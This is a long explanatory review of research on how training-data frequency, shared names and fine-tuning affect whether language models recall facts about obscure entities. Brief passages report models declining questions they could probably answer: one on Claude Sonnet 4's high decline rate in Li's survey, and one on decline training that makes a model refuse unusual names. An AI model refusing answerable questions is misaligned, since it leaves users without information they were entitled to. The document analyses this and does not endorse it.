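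Answers that were very common in the training text were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these were stock phrases the model had memorised.

Phrase counts would be particularly misleading for the two invented institutes. About a dozen pages discuss each, but "Water Research" and "Institute for" are common phrases, so plenty of training text would seem relevant to a question about the Harrowmere institute and not to one about the Tavrinmoor Institute.

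### Citation counts and invented authors

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They scored each answer by the share of distinct names, across the model's list and the true list, that the model had invented or left out. If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus someone else, one of the four names is invented and one is left out, so the score is 0.5.

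| Model | Error score, 0–2 citations | Error score, over 4,096 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Above 0.98 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Above 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 0.98 | 0.17 |

Claude's error score on the most famous papers was less than half that of the other two models, but all three failed almost completely on the least cited ones. Such papers are common. Of the 1.92 million papers Zhong and colleagues sampled from, 37 per cent had two citations or fewer.

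The relationship between citations and errors held in all eight scientific fields. Each doubling of citations reduced the odds of an error by 34 to 36 per cent after the researchers controlled for field, publication year, title length and number of authors.

These scores don't show how often a chatbot would volunteer invented authors, because the instructions required a list of names and didn't allow the model to decline. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. If the model gives the authors from a different paper with the same title, the scoring counts every name as invented.

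GPT-4o could fail to name a paper's authors and still have learned something about them. When the researchers gave it four author lists to choose from, it scored 79 per cent, corrected for guessing, on papers with at most two citations. Its score fell when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed well above chance. A low count may therefore mean that the model can't produce a fact unaided, even though its weights contain some trace of it.

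### A near-zero correlation for medical codes

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found that models made up codes only slightly more often for rarer medical concepts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Between 14 and 19 per cent of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition. The correlation between how common a concept is and how often the models made up a code for it was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation.

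The result challenges the other studies less than it seems to. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training text. Doctors often write about high blood pressure but rarely write its SNOMED code next to it, and a model needs to see the two together to learn the code. The researchers also counted a code as fabricated only if it did not exist, so they did not count a real code for the wrong disease, which is also a failure of recall. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the three models, chose the right code only 45 per cent of the time.

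The study shows that frequency can mean little when researchers count the wrong thing. How often a medical code appears in a hospital's records is a poor guide to how often it appears in a model's training data.

### Counting a generic name

Suppose the phrase "Institute for Soil and Water Research" occurs 4,000 times in a training corpus, and 12 of these refer to the Harrowmere institute. The rest refer to the state laboratory or to no particular institute. The Tavrinmoor Institute's name occurs 12 times and always refers to that institute. For each institute, two pages give the founding year.

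| Count | Harrowmere | Tavrinmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches for the name | 4,000 | 12 |
| Matches that refer to this institute | 12 | 12 |
| Pages that give its founding year | 2 | 2 |

A string search for "Harrowmere" finds 4,000 matches, but only 12 are about the entity in question and only 2 give its founding year. The search therefore overstates the amount of text about Harrowmere by a factor of about 333, and the number of times the text gives the founding year by a factor of 2,000. For Tavrinmoor, the search count is accurate for text about the entity and six times too high for text that gives the founding year.

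Errors this large can reverse a prediction. By Liu and colleagues' English threshold of 108 documents, the model should recall the fact if the count is 4,000 but not if it is 12. If BLOOM's accuracy rises evenly with each tenfold increase in documents, it would be about 26 per cent at 12 documents and about 51 per cent at 4,000. Both studies counted documents containing the answer as well as the name, so these are only rough comparisons. In a study with many such names, a string search would class obscure entities as well documented, and the model's wrong answers about them would make exposure look less important than it is.

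Searching for the name and the answer together can help a lot if the answer is distinctive. Few pages about the state laboratory mention Ilse Brandvold, who founded the Harrowmere institute. Searching for the name with "2011" helps much less, because many of the laboratory's pages will contain that year for other reasons.

Gottesman and colleagues compared an index built with entity linking against string searches for 1,000 entities, and had another model judge whether each passage was about the right entity. At least 97 per cent of the passages from the linked index were, even when they retrieved many passages per entity. The figure was 84 per cent for a search on the exact main name, and 27 per cent for a search that ignored capitals and included alternative names. In this comparison, the alternative names, which researchers often add to find passages they would otherwise miss, brought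 in more irrelevant text than useful text.

He and colleagues add up the counts for all the alternative names this way. They tried software that recognises names in context, but found it too imprecise or too slow for 11 terabytes. Some of the people they classed as famous may therefore just have common names. This would probably blur the difference between the two groups rather than create one.

Linked counts can also be wrong. If the database contains the state laboratory but not the Harrowmere institute, the software may assign Harrowmere's 12 mentions to the laboratory.

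Even an accurate count of one name can miss useful text that refers to the entity by another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often an entity is mentioned from how often each of its names appears. Pythia-12B, an open model, gave the right occupation for the DJ David Guetta but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. For questions that used the main name, total mentions under any name predicted accuracy better than mentions of that name alone. For Pythia-12B, total mentions had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy when the frequency of the name was held constant, while the frequency of the name had practically no correlation with accuracy when total mentions were held constant. Text that uses an entity's other names therefore seems to help, although the effect is small.

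Nishida and colleagues excluded names shared by several entities so that each question had one right answer. As a result, they did not test the names most likely to cause confusion.

### How the wording of a search changes the count

Many researchers count phrases with Infini-gram, a public index of several large text collections. It matches exact sequences of tokens, so small changes in the text can change the count. Zhong and colleagues searched it for paper titles together with the first author's name. For the most cited papers, they found an average of 661 matches when they capitalised titles like a sentence, as in "Attention is all you need", but only 18 when they capitalised every word. For papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, they found almost no matches with every word capitalised.

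The averages depend on a few extreme cases. Half of the most cited papers had about four or fewer matches in the first search, while one had more than 37,000.

Web searches, by contrast, can overcount mentions. "Is this tragic or comic", by H. White, has no citations, but Google reported 49.3 million results for its title and author. Zhong and colleagues saw no clear relationship between search results and citations until they removed the highest fifth of result counts in each citation group as outliers. They concluded that citation counts were the more stable measure. That is probably right, but the web searches support it less strongly because of the filtering.

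*Counting Clues* (2025), which used Infini-gram to count medical terms, notes that a space before a word can also change the result. A search that combines two terms looks for them at most 1,000 tokens apart, so it could miss a founder's name near the end of a long page. If either term is very common, the search gives only an estimate of the total.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats an exact count as a minimum because the search misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, and the index omits the text from the final stage of OLMo-2's training. This reasoning works for copies of a specific sentence, which the paper counts, but not for mentions of a generic name.

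A broader search can be more informative than a narrower one. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) counted mentions of 78 capital cities in three ways and compared the counts with how well models retained the facts after compression or other damage. Counting the capital's name alone gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.78, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for documents containing both country and capital and 0.23 to 0.53 for full sentences stating the fact. Capitals mostly have distinctive names, and few texts explicitly state that Paris is the capital of France. Counting the name alone would probably work much less well for names like Harrowmere's.

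### What the correlations leave open

Well-documented entities differ from obscure ones in many other ways. They are often older, so writers have had longer to repeat facts about them. English-language text covers some countries far better than others. A famous entity may also be a different kind of thing, such as a country rather than a small institute, with facts that are easier to guess.

Mention frequency can lead a model to the right answer by accident. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in the OLMo-2 training data, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log mention count. Early in training, models often choose whichever country they have seen more. This works for many pairs but fails for France and Brazil,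 because France gets about three times as many mentions although Brazil is much larger. A correct answer about a frequently mentioned country therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned its area.

Shared names may also account for part of the correlation with popularity. Mallen and colleagues wrote PopQA's questions by inserting an entity's name into a template. If an obscure painter has the same name as a famous footballer, a question about the painter's occupation contains nothing to rule out the footballer. A model that answers "footballer" gets the question wrong, and the error looks like it comes from too little text about the painter. Such errors would mostly affect questions about unpopular entities, so they would strengthen the correlation even if the model had learned the painter's occupation.

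Shared names can't fully explain the link between entity frequency and accuracy, because Nishida and colleagues removed shared names and still found that accuracy rose with frequency in every model whose training text they could count. Differences in age and subject don't fully explain it either, since Zhong and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for publication year and field. But no adjustment can cover every difference between famous and obscure entities, so Kandpal and colleagues also deleted documents from the training text and retrained a model.

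## Experiments that control what a model is trained on

To test whether more text improves recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each tenfold range of document counts, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, and deleted every document that mentioned both the entity in a chosen question and the entity in its answer. This removed about 30 per cent of C4. They trained a second model on the rest.

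The second model was much worse at questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models faced the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. However, the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't remove the effect. They could have measured it by training a third model after random deletions of the same size. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to account for such a large loss.

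The experiment is less informative about rare facts. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so deleting those documents changed little. Researchers have to add known amounts of text about rare facts to the training data to find out how much a model needs to learn one.

### Invented people with known biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generated 100,000 fictional people. Each had a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. The city of work depended on the employer, but everything else was chosen at random, so the other details could not be predicted from a person's name. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, beginning with a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

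The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training text.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Test questions answered correctly |
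|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

When trained on only one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly after 540 repetitions, but it couldn't answer most questions about it. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 repetitions. The smaller model did better on birth dates, getting 33 per cent right, apparently because they came straight after the name in every biography.

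To see what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for employers was right only about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost perfect. The model had learned to connect the employer with the combination of birth date, city, university and subject that came before it, rather than with Anya's name, so her name alone was little help in answering a question. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly straight after the person's name.

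A count of web pages can therefore overstate their usefulness as training data. If all dozen pages about the Tavrinmoor Institute copy one paragraph from its website, a model might complete the paragraph but fail to answer a question about who founded the institute. A dozen independently written pages would probably help much more.

However, real training data are more helpful than the one-biography experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training text, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Accuracy for people with one biography also rose when the text included varied biographies of other people, whom the researchers called celebrities. The web contains many question-and-answer pages and much varied text about famous people, so a large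 model may be able to answer questions about Tavrinmoor from a single description.

But a model may be able to use a stored fact in only one direction. In another part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models could almost never name a person from facts about them, even when they had stored those facts perfectly. A model might know who founded the Tavrinmoor Institute but fail to name the institute when asked what that person founded.

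### Storage capacity and repeated exposure

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They used the same kind of biographies, covering up to 20 million people, and models with 1 million to 500 million weights. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording.

They measured the stored information in bits. The details of one person are a choice among 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. This comes to:

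log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The name adds a few more bits. The researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored from its errors, then divide by its number of weights.

The best models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. At these rates, a model with 100 million weights could store the details of about 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures, or 1.9 million after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

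Training a model to store as many facts as it can hold takes roughly 1,000 exposures per fact, but this does not mean that a model needs that many to learn any one fact. Models with spare capacity learned nearly all the facts from the same training.

In these experiments every fact appeared equally often, unlike on the web. The researchers therefore ran a second set in which only an eighth of the text was about the people of interest. The rest was about 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared. With 100 exposures to each fact of interest, the extra text reduced the model's capacity for those facts by a factor of 20. Even with 300 exposures, capacity was a third of what 100 exposures had achieved without the extra text.

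The model's capacity for the other facts fell when the extra text consisted of facts that hardly ever recurred. The web has plenty of these, such as product serial numbers. When the extra text repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, capacity didn't fall at all, so the amount of extra text wasn't the problem.

Starting every useful biography with the same special marker prevented most of the loss. Capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia passage. If large models pick up similar signals, they could learn more from a mention on a site full of reliable, recurring facts than from one on a random page.

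The facts of interest had at least 100 exposures, and the people in the extra text had no more than 0.2 exposures on average. None of the tests used facts with about a dozen exposures, so they don't show whether a model would learn the founding year of an institute as obscure as Tavrinmoor.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Suppose someone asks who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research in Harrowmere, and the model answers Paul Okerlund, who founded the state laboratory of the same name. The question names the town, so it isn't ambiguous. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call errors like this knowledge overshadowing. It occurs when two sets of training statements share words and the model answers a question about the smaller set with the answer from the larger one.

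The words common to both sets are the shared tokens. The words that tell the sets apart are the distinguishing tokens. Say the state laboratory is in an invented city called Corvane. The parts are then:

| | State laboratory | Harrowmere institute |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | Who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research in | Who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research in |
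| Distinguishing token | Corvane | Harrowmere |
| Correct answer | Paul Okerlund | Ilse Brandvold |

The researchers measure overshadowing with a relative error rate, R. In this example:

R = (probability of answering "Okerlund" for Harrowmere) ÷ (probability of answering "Okerlund" for Corvane)

Dividing by the second probability allows for models that haven't learned the common answer well.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on artificial facts and varied how many statements belonged to each set. They reported relative error rates for questions about where an event took place.

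| Model | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The training data included the right answer to every rare question, so missing text doesn't explain these errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, expressed the pattern as a law with three variables:

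- relative popularity, P = statements in the larger set ÷ statements in the smaller set
- relative length, L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens
- model size, S = number of weights

When only one of these changes, the law gives the error rate as:

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) or R = γ log(S/S₀)

The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold increase in P, for example, always adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. For Llama-2 in the table above, raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 added about 23 points.

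They fitted the law to models trained on statements made of random tokens and used it to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8 per cent on average, which is like predicting 54 per cent when the true error rate is 50. The law can't hold for every ratio, because R can't keep rising once the model always gives the common answer. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, Llama-2 already reached 100 per cent at a ratio of 100 to 1.

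### An example with two namesakes

About 1,200 pages discuss the state laboratory and 12 discuss the Harrowmere institute, so P is 100. If every word is one token, the question has ten shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so L is (10 + 1) ÷ 1, or 11.

We can roughly estimate the consequences from Llama-2's error rates on the location questions. Suppose the model answers "Okerlund" 95 per cent of the time when the question mentions Corvane. It would then wrongly name Okerlund as Harrowmere's founder 0.744 × 0.95, or about 71 per cent, of the time. If there were 120 pages about Harrowmere instead of 12, P would be 10 and the figure would fall to 0.512 × 0.95, or about 49 per cent.

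The person asking can't change P but can change L. If they ask about the institute "in Harrowmere, with nine staff", there are four distinguishing words and L falls to 14 ÷ 4, or 3.5. By the law, the error rate should fall too, although the extra words can help only if the model connects them with the right institute. Adding general background would have the opposite effect. For example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened it. The model answered 0 per cent when the question was short, but 50 per cent when they listed the rest of the box's contents.

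If the question doesn't mention Harrowmere at all, it has no distinguishing tokens and the law doesn't apply.

The distinguishing words in the experiments are different each time, whereas pages about a real pair of namesakes may repeat the same ones. In a sample from the location task, five unrelated statements have the answer Dubai and a sixth has the answer Istanbul, so the model can do well by ignoring the distinguishing words and answering "Dubai". If many pages about the state laboratory mention Corvane, a model is more likely to learn that the city matters, and the two institutes may be easier to tell apart than the experiments suggest. But pages that name Okerlund without mentioning any city would have the opposite effect.

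The effect of model size is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models overshadow more, but in their 2024 tests on random tokens, the average error rate rose only from 77.3 per cent for a Pythia model with 160 million weights to 82.1 per cent for one with 2.8 billion. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models through repeated passes over similar data. Overshadowing often approached 100 per cent early in training, then fell to zero. It started and ended sooner in larger models.

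Huang and colleagues suggest that common statements cause most of the model's total error at first, so training mainly improves its predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements cause a larger share of the remaining error, and training begins to improve its predictions of those too. This improvement took longer to begin with larger datasets. The researchers suspect that overshadowing persists in released models because training ends before the model has learned the rare statements well enough. A model trained on trillions of words may never adequately learn facts that appear on only a dozen pages.

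Released models make mistakes that look like overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, a paper by Yi Tay and others. It named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. But because the training data is secret and this was a single question, nobody can tell whether the model had ever learned the right answer.

### Reducing the pull of the common answer

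Zhang and colleagues also developed CoDA, a method that changes how a model chooses its answer and requires no further training. It deletes words from the question one at a time to find one that has little effect on the model's predictions. It then favours answers that become more likely when that word is present.

Suppose that for the full Harrowmere question, the model gives Okerlund a probability of 0.60 and Brandvold 0.15. Without the word "Harrowmere", the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.02. CoDA scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability with the word divided by its probability without it:

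- Okerlund: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = −0.15
- Brandvold: ln(0.15 ÷ 0.02) = 2.01

Brandvold has the higher score, so CoDA chooses her although the model considered Okerlund four times as likely.

CoDA only considers answers at least 1 per cent as likely as the top one. The cut-off here is 0.006, so CoDA couldn't have chosen Brandvold if the model had given her a probability of 0.001. The method can help when a namesake hides a fact, but only if the model has learned that fact.

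CoDA helped most on questions made of random tokens, where it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent. On questions about when invented events took place, it raised Llama-2's accuracy from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent. On these two sets of questions, asking the models to reflect on their answers raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and choosing the most consistent of several answers lowered it slightly.

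These are large improvements, but about half of the random-token answers were still wrong, and the researchers didn't test CoDA on entities that share a name. CoDA also needs the model's probabilities and has to run the model again for each word it tries deleting, so someone typing into a chatbot can't use it.

### Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

A developer might try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by fine-tuning it on facts about obscure entities. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model worse at recalling facts it had already learned.

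The researchers first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already answer correctly. They gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36 per cent of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts.

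The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but it answered the separate questions less accurately. When every fact in the fine-tuning set was unknown, accuracy on facts that the model had originally known well fell from 95.6 per cent after early stopping to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes.

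Across all the fine-tuning sets, a simple formula described the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of facts that the set didn't contain. For example, learning where one entity is located could increase errors about who founded another.

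Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. The new answers may also interfere with old ones more directly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. If so, teaching a model that Ilse Brandvold founded the Harrowmere institute could lead it to say she founded other places.

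PaLM 2-S was most accurate, at 43.6 per cent overall, when fine-tuned only on facts it had sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Fine-tuning only on facts it had always got right gave 40.5 per cent. The gain was mainly on other facts it had answered inconsistently, where accuracy was 69.9 rather than 60.1 per cent. Models may often store facts about obscure entities this weakly, so an assistant fine-tuned only on famous examples could fail to use some of what it has stored about obscure ones.

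### Training a model to decline

Developers can also use unknown facts to teach a model when not to answer. Kang and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Gekhman and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were specific names and dates, the model tends to make up names and dates, but if they were "I don't know", it tends to decline.

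Gekhman and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning set in which half the facts were unknown, and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". After early stopping, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the replacement, it answered everything and got 43.0 per cent right. The table gives these results, and those after 50 passes, as shares of all the test questions.

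| Fine-tuning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, training the model to decline removed about 35 percentage points of wrong answers and about 7 points of right ones. So, on balance, the model could have correctly answered about one in six of the questions it declined. If a right answer adds a point and a wrong answer subtracts a point, this training raises the average score from −0.14 to 0.14. R-Tuning, a 2023 method that trains models to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge, also improved accuracy on the questions that models chose to answer.

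The test doesn't show whether the correct answers that the model lost were mostly about obscure entities. They may well have been, because many of the examples labelled "I don't know" probably concern obscure entities, and the model could learn to decline whenever a name looks unusual. It would then refuse questions about Tavrinmoor even if it had learned the institute's founding year.

Shared names cause a different problem because this training relies on an answer key. Suppose the model always answers "Okerlund" when asked who founded the Institute for Soil and Water Research. If the key lists "Okerlund", the fact counts as well known and the model learns to answer. If the key instead lists "Brandvold", who founded another institute with the same name, the question counts as unknown and the model learns to decline it, even though it knows a great deal about the state laboratory Okerlund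 founded.

One of Gekhman and colleagues' examples of an unknown fact involves an ambiguous name. The expected answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County, Minnesota, but several American towns are called Benedict. The model's guesses included Louisiana and Texas, so it may not have known about any of these towns, but a model that correctly located the Benedict in Nebraska would also have been marked wrong.

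### Applying the results to larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current chatbots. The largest model in the storage measurements had 500 million weights, and the largest in the overshadowing experiments had 13 billion. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, because just sorting the facts took more than 15 million model runs.

There is reasonable evidence that the general effects carry over. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same benefit from varied text when they used more realistic biographies written by a Llama model. They also cite later work that confirmed their findings on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights. Gekhman and colleagues list several other groups with similar results, and note that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

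The exact numbers are less likely to hold for released assistants, partly because random biographies lack the clues that real names often give. Released assistants also get other training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses to guide the model. The effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on fabrication is still disputed, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

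Allen-Zhu and Li gave each invented person a unique full name, so their biographies can't show what happens when two people share one. Researchers could test this with a small change to the method, giving pairs of people the same name and varying the number of biographies for each person. They could then ask the model for a birth date, with and without mentioning the birth city, and count how many of the wrong dates belonged to the other person with that name.

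## Testing released models on real names

Two surveys published in 2026 asked released models about thousands of real people, organisations and software tools. Models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as researchers with unusual names. It is hard to tell whether the names themselves cause this difference, because there may also be less English text about the researchers with common East Asian names. The models' answers also usually showed more knowledge of a tool than of the person who made it.

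### How the two surveys score answers

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, 345 of them about computer scientists. In each of those 345, Li asked for a researcher's subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work, and told the model to say so if it didn't know the person. The analysis of which researchers models recognise covers 140 of the 201 models.

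Asking for a second fact guards against guessing. The bibliographic database OpenAlex lists Dan Schatzberg under computer architecture, a subfield popular enough that a model could guess it. The right subfield alone earns half a point. To earn the full point, the model must also give a detail such as Boston University or one of his systems.

Li and Shi compared very different entities on one scale, which they call NameRank. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 entities, including academics, athletes, companies and software. An entity's score is the share of models that recognise it, so a score of 12 per cent means about four of the 36 recognised it.

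| | Li | Li and Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Information given with a person's name | The field, computer science | Role, affiliation and field |
| Needed for full credit | Right subfield and one matching detail | One specific true fact that the question didn't supply |
| Answer about a namesake | No credit | No credit |
| Declining | No credit | No credit |

Both surveys use Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the answers. For Li's questions, it compares each answer with a list of the researcher's papers, systems, affiliations and co-authors. For NameRank, it gets a short reference biography, but can also accept a fact not in it if it can verify that fact from its own knowledge.

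The percentages depend on which model judges the answers. When Li and Shi had three models judge the same 538 answers, Gemini marked 57 per cent as showing recognition and GPT-5.1 marked 42 per cent. For computer science faculty, the figures were 58 and 28 per cent. All three judges ranked the groups of entities in the same order, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages.

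Grading answers about people with namesakes requires a knowledgeable judge. Li and Shi tried scoring answers by their similarity to the reference biography, but completely invented biographies of researchers with common names scored high because they described the right field. The judge found no creditable fact in roughly a third of the about 128,000 answers in which the model didn't decline. Some of these answers may have been true of a namesake, but neither survey reports how many.

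### What the models recognised

Citations are a weak guide to recognition. Li compared recognition with each researcher's citations and h-index (the largest number h for which the person has h papers with at least h citations each). The two measures together explained about 35 per cent of the variance in recognition. Average recognition rose from 7 per cent for researchers with fewer than 100 citations to 59 per cent for those with more than 10,000.

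Li and Shi got a lower figure for 603 researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations. Citations and h-index each explained about 22 per cent of the variance, and together they explained 28 per cent. The lower figure is partly to be expected, because leaving out the least and most cited people removes some of the variation that citations could explain.

A well-known tool or method helped much more. In Li's survey, researchers connected with a very popular software project, or with something that has its own Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86 per cent. Other researchers with similar citation counts averaged 34 per cent. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, a widely used method for making language models run faster, had only about 3,000 citations in OpenAlex, but every model recognised him.

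Li and Shi compared ten makers with a tool or company each had made or led. The tool or company scored higher in seven pairs. The table shows five of the ten pairs.

| Maker | Recognition | Tool or company | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiayi Weng | 22% | Tianshou | 78% |
| Tri Dao | 72% | FlashAttention | 94% |
| Harrison Chase | 75% | LangChain | 94% |
| Andrej Karpathy | 86% | nanoGPT | 78% |
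| Mira Murati | 78% | Thinking Machines Lab | 17% |

Ten hand-picked pairs can't show how common this is, but the larger groups have a similar pattern. Average recognition was 92 per cent for named machine-learning methods, 87 per cent for open-source projects, 55 per cent for computer science faculty and 9 per cent for people in the long contributor list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Appearing in a famous document evidently does little to help models recognize a person's name if the document contains nothing else about them.

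Text about a tool often leaves out its maker, and the models' answers reflect this. Every answer about Harrison Chase mentioned LangChain, but only 22 per cent of answers about LangChain mentioned Chase. Li and Shi also tried naming the tool in the question about its maker. Across 11 pairs, recognition of the maker fell by an average of 1 percentage point, so the extra clue didn't help models recall anything else about these people, although the questions already gave each person's role.

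For organisations and places, accuracy depends on the kind of fact as well as the entity. Li asked 557 questions based on Wikidata, many of them about universities, museums, bridges and towns. For entities with articles in at least 16 Wikipedia languages, models got 73 per cent of names right but only 47 per cent of founding or opening years. For entities with one to five articles, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Li suggests that thousands of pages may include a famous bridge's name but not its opening year.

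The founding years of journals were about 20 points easier for models than the number of Wikipedia articles would predict, and the founding years of towns and other places were about 31 points harder. A journal's name appears next to a date in every citation, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of one article. An institute like Harrowmere's might therefore be easier for models to learn about if it published a journal, even if it was no better known.

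Models differ greatly in whether they invent an answer or decline. On the three most obscure of Li's seven difficulty levels, when GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-5 models did so only 3 to 4 per cent of the time and otherwise declined. A model may also decline questions it could answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the questions at the fifth level and had an overall accuracy of 51 per cent, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent and had an overall accuracy of 73 per cent. The newer model may well have known many of the answers, but Li couldn't check this.

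Among 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The gain was 30 points at the fourth difficulty level but only 2 at the seventh, partly because Li built the seventh level from questions that none of the six reference models answered correctly. Release date made no detectable difference among models of the same size, so better training methods have apparently done little to help small models store more facts.

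### Testing the effect of a common name

According to Li, the average recognition rate was 22.6 per cent for researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6 per cent for researchers with uniquely spelled names, after controlling for citations. Li and Shi repeat this twofold difference but didn't measure it again, so the evidence comes from one survey.

The control for citations is least reliable for the people it matters most for, because OpenAlex sometimes credits them with a namesake's papers. In a table of highly cited but little-recognised researchers, Li lists three who work on computer systems and marks two of them as having someone else's citations, although Li's text gives the figure as three out of four. One of these researchers appeared to have 46,000 citations, but only 6 per cent of models recognised that person.

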